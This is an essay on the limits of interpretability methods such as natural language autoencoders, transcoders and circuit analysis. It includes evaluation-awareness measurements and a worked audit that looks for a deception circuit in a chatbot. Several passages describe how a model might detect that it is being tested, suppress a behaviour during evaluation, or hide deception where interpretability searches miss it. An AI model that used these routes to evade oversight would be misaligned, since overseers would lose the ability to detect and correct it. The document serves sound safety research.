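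A description can contain a false claim and still allow perfect reconstruction. In the |x| network, an input of 0.7 produces hidden activations of (0.7, 0). Suppose a verbalizer writes "the input is 0.7, and the network is about to flip its sign". The second claim is false because the network never flips the sign of a positive number, but a reconstructor that uses only the number still returns (0.7, 0) exactly. If the reconstruction is exact for every input, the explained variance is 1.

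Even the identifying part can be false. Suppose the verbalizer always writes the input with the wrong sign, and the reconstructor has learned to reverse it. The text for 0.7 is then "the input is −0.7", and every text is wrong, but the score is still perfect. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that consistently exchanging one text for another leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor undoes the exchange. Even a perfect score therefore does not guarantee that a person can learn the truth from the text.

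Training can also fail to reward a text that is true and informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The text "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them, but the reconstructor must return a single vector of length 1. If it returns the vector pointing right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. The average error is also 2 without any text, so training does not reward the verbalizer for writing "horizontal".

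Šekrst and Geld accept that the rhyme and reward edits show a causal link between the activation and the output. But they draw a weaker conclusion from the reward experiment than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who take it as evidence of what Opus believed. They argue that the added vector may have worked like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized, and that it would affect a representation of the task's instructions just as it would affect a belief. This seems right, because the experiment tests whether changing the activation changes the answer, and several descriptions of the activation predict the same change.

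The same gap matters more for *evaluation awareness*, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text describing the activation at any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those evaluations Opus never mentioned a test in its own words. Two ordinary coding sessions, or 4 per cent, also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of aware responses rose when the researchers steered Opus towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation which only recorded how artificial a prompt looked would pass all of these checks. They conclude that the advice to confirm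 findings by other methods fails where people need it most, because nobody can directly observe a production model's belief or hidden goal.

As a remedy, they propose using the reconstructor to test the characterizing clause. A researcher can edit only that clause and see whether the reconstructor's estimate changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the clause no support, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two estimates, and the clause has to predict what the model then does. They would also report identifying and characterizing claims separately, and require stronger checks where a mistake would do more harm.

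### How often the texts mislead

Later experiments measured how often the problem raised in this objection occurs. Lek and colleagues checked the descriptions from the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models against the text each activation came from. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. In one example, the source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description calls him Kristopher Ellis, among other names. The description does correctly identify a sentence about somebody's real name. The descriptions still contained enough information for another language model, using them alone, to pick the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

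More training may not reduce invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a text worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so they expected training to reduce invention, but the rate stayed flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models, invention increased as the reconstruction improved. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the text to remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. In the four-arrow example, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out the upward arrow when the blurred copy lies between up and right. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in invented claims.

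Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in the texts of a released NLA. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims, though this is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. The reconstruction also stayed good when the texts were paraphrased and became much worse when the content words were removed, so the general topic seems to account for most of the score. The warm start also affects how plausible the claims are. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which other researchers used deliberately false descriptions for the warm start. The explained variance ended at 0.68, against 0.70 with normal descriptions, but a judge rated only 0.7 per cent of the claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent.

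Denamganaï tested whether the NLA's texts help a reader tell true claims about a conversation from false ones. The activations came from running Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight false versions of each, which differed in one or two claims. A judge model then had to find the true account using only the NLA's text. It scored 0.615, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.563 even with a text from an unrelated conversation, because some false versions look suspicious on their own. The right text therefore gave only 12 per cent of the possible improvement over that baseline, and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. Given the conversation itself, the judge was almost perfect. When the false options were accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 from the NLA's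 text, so it could use the texts to identify the conversation far better than to distinguish true claims about it from false ones.

These tests concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and also answered the same questions without it, which showed whether the hint had changed the answer. On one set of questions, a linear probe on the activation ranked a case where the hint had changed the answer above one where it had not 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 87 per cent for Gemma. Across the two models, none of the more than a thousand NLA texts at that position mentioned a hint, though the NLAs might have mentioned it at another token. The result still shows that a claim about processing can have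 a checkable answer, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of Šekrst and Geld, and that the texts can omit the answer when the activation contains it.

### Explanations that have to run

An NLA's reconstructor is trained together with the verbalizer and can adapt to the way the verbalizer writes. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses a harder test, in which an ordinary language model has to do part of a network's computation using written explanations.

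Paulo and Belrose began with a transcoder for one MLP of Pythia 160M. It had 32,768 latents, 32 of them active on any token, and a linear shortcut from input to output. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. A second model, Llama 3 8B, read each explanation with a new passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings to match the usual spread of each latent's activations, kept the 32 highest, and passed the result through the transcoder's decoder into the rest of Pythia.

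| What runs in place of the MLP | Share of training data after which the original Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
| The transcoder | 25 per cent |
| The transcoder, with all latent activations predicted from explanations | 10 to 15 per cent |

The rewritten model performed about as badly as one with the MLP's output replaced by zeros, so the explanations, as Llama used them, contributed almost nothing. A more exact rescaling did better than zeros, so calibration accounts for some of the loss. Without any rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

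The main difficulty is that an explanation must also predict when a latent is inactive. If Llama wrongly activated 1 per cent of the inactive latents, about 330 would be active by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. Its actual error rate was around 20 per cent, or more than 6,000 latents. An explanation such as "words about travel" may fit every example checked but still be far too vague to compute with.

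Tigges and colleagues later had better results simulating neurons from descriptions. But they simulated only strong activations, in a different model, so the two studies do not measure progress on the same task.

### Which of these is a surrogate?

All of these methods fit something, so they differ only in what runs in place of the network and what the resulting claim is about. Paulo and Belrose's rewritten layer is clearly a surrogate, because the transcoder already stands in for the MLP, Llama and the explanations replace the transcoder's encoder, and the loss measures how well the combination replaces the MLP.

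An NLA is a surrogate for an activation h when the reconstructor's estimate replaces h, as in the attempt that failed on Opus and worked on Haiku. When researchers only add the difference between two estimates to h, the original activation remains and the original layers compute the answer. The NLA then supplies a direction, as a probe or a sparse autoencoder can.

If people only read the texts, the original network runs unchanged and the verbalizer is a kind of probe. It is much more expressive than a linear classifier and closer to a language model that writes captions for an image network, so some of what it writes may come from its own training rather than from the activations. "Opus plans to rhyme with rabbit" is therefore a hypothesis about Opus, supported by the edited couplet but not by the explained variance.

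The texts become a substitute for the activations when someone searches them instead of the activations and draws conclusions from what is missing. Suppose a safety team looks through thousands of NLA texts for signs that hints influence a model's answers, finds none, and reports that the hints have no influence. That report would have been wrong in Denamganaï's experiment, where a linear probe could find the evidence in the same activations.

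## What evidence carries a finding from a surrogate to the original network?

Researchers need evidence from the original network to show that a surrogate's finding applies to it, and how much they need depends on the conclusion. Showing that an activation contains certain information takes far less evidence than showing how the network uses that information.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, including the functional substitution and mechanistic faithfulness described earlier.

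| Level | What it claims | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activation carries some information about the feature | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activation |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, can read the feature accurately | A decoder of that kind explains nearly all of the feature's variance |
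| Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction | The direction found matches the true one, apart from sign and length |
| Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activation | The network behaves as before when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Causal deployment | Behaviour depends on the feature in the way claimed | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
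| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account describes how the network computes | The account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to |

Identification is unusual because nobody knows the true directions in a trained language model. Researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as agreement between repeated fits or a proof that only one set of directions is consistent with the data.

Shi and colleagues stress that one level does not always imply another. A feature can be accessible without being identified. For example, a probe can read the first letter of "short" even when the latent for that letter is inactive. A stand-in can also pass the substitution test without being faithful, like the transcoder that reproduced both layers of the XOR network but skipped the step between them. In the (a, b) network, the direction of a can be identified even though the output does not depend on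 it.

Accessibility also depends on the decoder, which matters for claims that a feature is absent. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A linear decoder explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. But ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂ except when both features are present, so this nonlinear decoder explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or 99 per cent when p = 0.01. A team that used only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the network barely represents either feature.

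### Where claims go beyond the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three questions, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before: whether A and B occur together, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. They also list seven gaps between what experiments show and what people conclude. The last column below gives ways to narrow each one.

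| What the experiment shows | What people may conclude | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit produces the behaviour | No other circuit does | Searching for alternatives |
| A feature and a behaviour occur together | The feature causes the behaviour | Changing the feature |
| A probe can decode a concept | The network computes with it | Removing the concept and checking the output |
| A component matters on the tested inputs | It matters everywhere | Testing other kinds of input |
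| One direction predicts a concept best | The concept lies only along that direction | Testing several directions together |
| Changing a component can produce the behaviour | The behaviour requires that component | Removing the component |
| A fitted model has a low error | It has found the true features | Showing that no other solution fits as well |

Suppose a harmful request turns on two warning units in a network, and either one is enough to cause a refusal. Removing only one unit doesn't stop the refusal, because the other still works. Language models can have similar backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a "hydra effect", in which removing a component that seemed important leaves the behaviour intact.

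Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported. They judged the strength of each claim by its verb, and they acknowledge that words such as "encodes" may just be a convention of the field. The figure therefore measures how often the wording allows a stronger reading, not how often the researchers were wrong.

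### What each check rules out

An intervention in the original network can show that a mechanism does not exist only in the stand-in, as long as the original's own layers compute the result. That is why the change from Austin to Sacramento told researchers something about Haiku. Barez and colleagues propose two scores for such tests:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (original performance),
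sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (original performance).

If a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, 72 per cent with only the circuit intact and 18 per cent with the circuit removed, the circuit's sufficiency is 72/90 and its necessity is 1 − 18/90, both 0.8. Researchers need both scores because they can differ. In the refusal example, each warning unit has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. The scores also depend on how often guessing succeeds. On yes-or-no questions, the model would still be right about half the time with everything it needs removed, so necessity would be only 1 − 50/90, or 0.44. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test on random sets of components the same size as the circuit.

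Testing a surrogate on new kinds of input can show that it matches the network only on the kinds it was fitted to, as happened with the projections fitted to bracket strings. Such tests cannot rule out failures on untested kinds of input.

To rule out results that a method would also give on an untrained network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a statistical test. The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. For the test, researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and compute

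p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that such a score would be unusual for a random network. The paper compared probes on the language model BERT with probes on 20 random copies of it. At every layer of the trained model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

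With 20 copies, p can't be smaller than 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5 per cent threshold only if it beats every copy. Testing twelve layers at once, with the simplest correction for multiple tests, would take at least 239 copies. Failing the test with only 20 copies is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing. Passing it doesn't show much either, and the paper calls this comparison "a very low bar".

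Refitting with a new random seed shows whether a result depends on that seed, but other choices can matter much more. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit that chooses between two names, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of which layers matter most and how large the circuit is, like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

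Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers produced the behaviour, and the next (28 per cent) was that a small circuit mainly in the late layers did. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced disagreement only to 73.1 per cent, while fixing the measure used to evaluate circuits reduced it to 59.4 per cent.

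Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Disagreement was 27 per cent between circuits of the same size when the statements named only the layers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry information, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree. The study covers one model and one task.

Mahale proposes that a company should file a claim only if a large majority of defensible settings support it. The most lenient rule tested requires at least 80 per cent. This would help, but a company could still list many nearly identical settings, and all the settings could miss the same problem.

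Reporting the unexplained remainder at least shows readers how much a surrogate might have missed. An average remainder is not enough, because the remainder can be concentrated on unusual inputs. Suppose a transcoder fails to explain 5 per cent of the variance on ordinary text but 90 per cent on scrambled text, which makes up 2 per cent of the inputs. If both kinds of text have equal variance, the average is below 7 per cent, even though the transcoder fails on scrambled text. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report which inputs a method handles badly, as well as its overall scores.

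### An audit for deception

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a chatbot deceives its users. The team trains a cross-layer transcoder for the chatbot and builds attribution graphs for 500 prompts that give it a reason to lie. The team searches each graph for latents that represent the true answer and latents that suppress it, finds none, and reports, "No circuit for deception was found in the replacement model."

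This can be correct even if the original chatbot has such a circuit. The circuit could be in the error nodes, in the attention patterns that the graphs treat as fixed, or in latents that the team mislabeled.

The transcoder may even have removed the evidence of the lie. If the chatbot computes the true answer and then suppresses it, a transcoder that skips steps, like the one for the XOR network, could map the prompt directly to the false answer, reproducing the chatbot's output exactly without any latent for the true answer.

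The chatbot may also not have needed the circuit for these prompts, or it may have detected that it was being tested. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) points out that a model that suppresses a property during an evaluation can behave exactly like a model without it. Looking inside the model can help only if the test prompts leave some trace of the circuit in the activations.

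*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the general problem as a theorem. Two internal states differ if an instrument gives different readings for them, but they may also differ when the readings are the same, unless the instrument loses no information. In the (a, b) network, for example, an instrument that reads only a cannot distinguish (3, 1) from (3, −1).

A positive finding would have been easier to check. If the team had found a circuit, it could have changed the corresponding values in the original chatbot and seen whether the chatbot stopped lying. A negative finding gives the team nothing to change, so it has to test the search itself. It would need to do at least the following:

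1. **Define the behaviour.** Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list as open questions what deception is and whether current models have the mental states it requires. The team can avoid these questions by looking for cases where the chatbot gives a false answer but answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to lie.
2. **Check that the replacement model lies too.** On such cases, it should give the same false answers as the original without borrowing error terms from the original's run.
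3. **Test what the graphs leave out.** The team can pair each prompt with one that is the same except for the reason to lie, run both through the original, and copy only the error terms from one run to the other. If this turns a false answer into a true one, the error terms carry something that the search missed. The team can test the attention patterns in the same way.
4. **Repeat the search.** It should use new transcoders and other defensible settings, as well as new seeds.
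5. **Measure how often the search succeeds.** Other researchers can train copies of the chatbot to deceive in known ways and mix them with honest copies. The team then repeats the whole procedure on each copy without knowing which is which.

A negative result is stronger evidence when the search has a higher success rate. Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the chatbot has a deception circuit, and the search never reports a circuit that isn't there. If the search finds 90 per cent of real circuits, a negative result lowers the chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 per cent. If it finds only 30 per cent, the chance falls only to about 15 per cent. Measuring the success rate takes many copies. Even if the search finds the circuits in all of 30 deceptive copies, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 90 per cent.

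A chatbot that learned to deceive on its own may also deceive differently from copies trained to do so. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that access to a model's internal activations did not seem to help auditors detect unfamiliar kinds of deception, though this varied with the model and the type of lie. A plausible reason is that the probes had specialized in the deception they were trained on.

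If all the tests went well, the team could report that they found no such circuits in the chatbot on these kinds of prompts, using a search that usually finds circuits like the planted ones. That claim about the original network is useful, but much narrower than "the chatbot has no circuit for deception".

### What must an explanation achieve?

Even if the team finds a circuit and its interventions work, researchers disagree about what else the circuit must do to explain the chatbot's behaviour.

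In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations at every layer, on a stated set of inputs. They call this *explanatory faithfulness*. They argue that a network which generalizes to new inputs must have learned some structure, and that its internal computations already explain its behaviour, so researchers have something definite to find. An explanation that only predicts outputs may be plausible but wrong about those computations.

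Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to describe the same mechanism that the network uses, but this definition is too weak to ensure that. The XOR transcoder meets the definition because it matched the network's state after each of the two layers, but it reached the second state by different steps. The definition should also require the intermediate values to match after interventions, a test that the transcoder would fail.

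A harder objection is that several explanations may pass every test in use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then enumerated its circuits. They found 85 that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

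Two different interpretations can fit every value of the same unit. Suppose a unit computes s = a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. If we treat values above 0.5 as true, the unit computes "a or b". If we treat only values above 1.5 as true, it computes "a and b".

An intervention can rule out both readings if the rest of the network computes ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which is 1 when s = 1 and 0 when s is 0 or 2. Under the "or" reading, 1 and 2 are equivalent, but replacing 2 with 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. Under the "and" reading, 0 and 1 are equivalent, but replacing 0 with 1 also changes the output, so the unit is counting rather than computing either gate.

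However, interventions can leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also compared their network with two different algorithms for XOR, using the interchange interventions behind distributed alignment search. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. The numbers somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a circuit with one superfluous connection added counts as a separate circuit, but that does not explain how two different algorithms could both match perfectly.

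Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 for two units per hidden layer to 910,000 for five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. All these networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear to explain why.

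Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has exactly one true internal explanation. Non-uniqueness does not refute this, because the weights determine a single calculation. But if the tests cannot distinguish the correct summary of that calculation from its rivals, passing them does not show that a summary is correct. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, including a requirement to account for everything a circuit leaves out.

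Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid the problem by testing whether two models share a mechanism without describing the mechanism. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. If the two models share a mechanism, each model's activations should be at least as similar to the other model's as to those of its own variants. In a test with hand-written transformers, the score from this comparison was high for models that used the same method, averaged 0.43 for models that used different sorting-based methods, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

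On the task with two names, average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study Pythia-160M to learn how Pythia-2.8B does the task. This would be a good way to justify using a small model as a surrogate for a large one, except that making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit in both models, so someone has to find the large model's circuit first. Mahale's results on GPT-2 Small suggest that different analysts might choose different components.

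Pragmatists do not think an explanation has to be unique. Williams and colleagues note that biologists can study a neuron as a unit that fires or as a set of ion channels that open and close, and that neither description is the only true one. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar position, but adds that how well an explanation performs is objective once researchers have specified the task. It also recommends that they report their uncertainty, which would be large when several explanations fit equally well.

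Nanda and colleagues (2025) make another pragmatic proposal, which is to judge interpretability by success on practical test tasks chosen to lead towards a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoders can work on familiar data but fail on new kinds of data.

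This reply allows that some tools are useful without a true account of the network. Accessibility is enough for an alarm that detects known types of lies, because labelled examples show how often it fails. But there are no labelled examples of the lies a chatbot might tell in untested situations. To predict those, a pragmatist needs an account that stays accurate under new inputs and interventions, and the best reason to expect an account to do so is that it follows the steps the chatbot actually takes.
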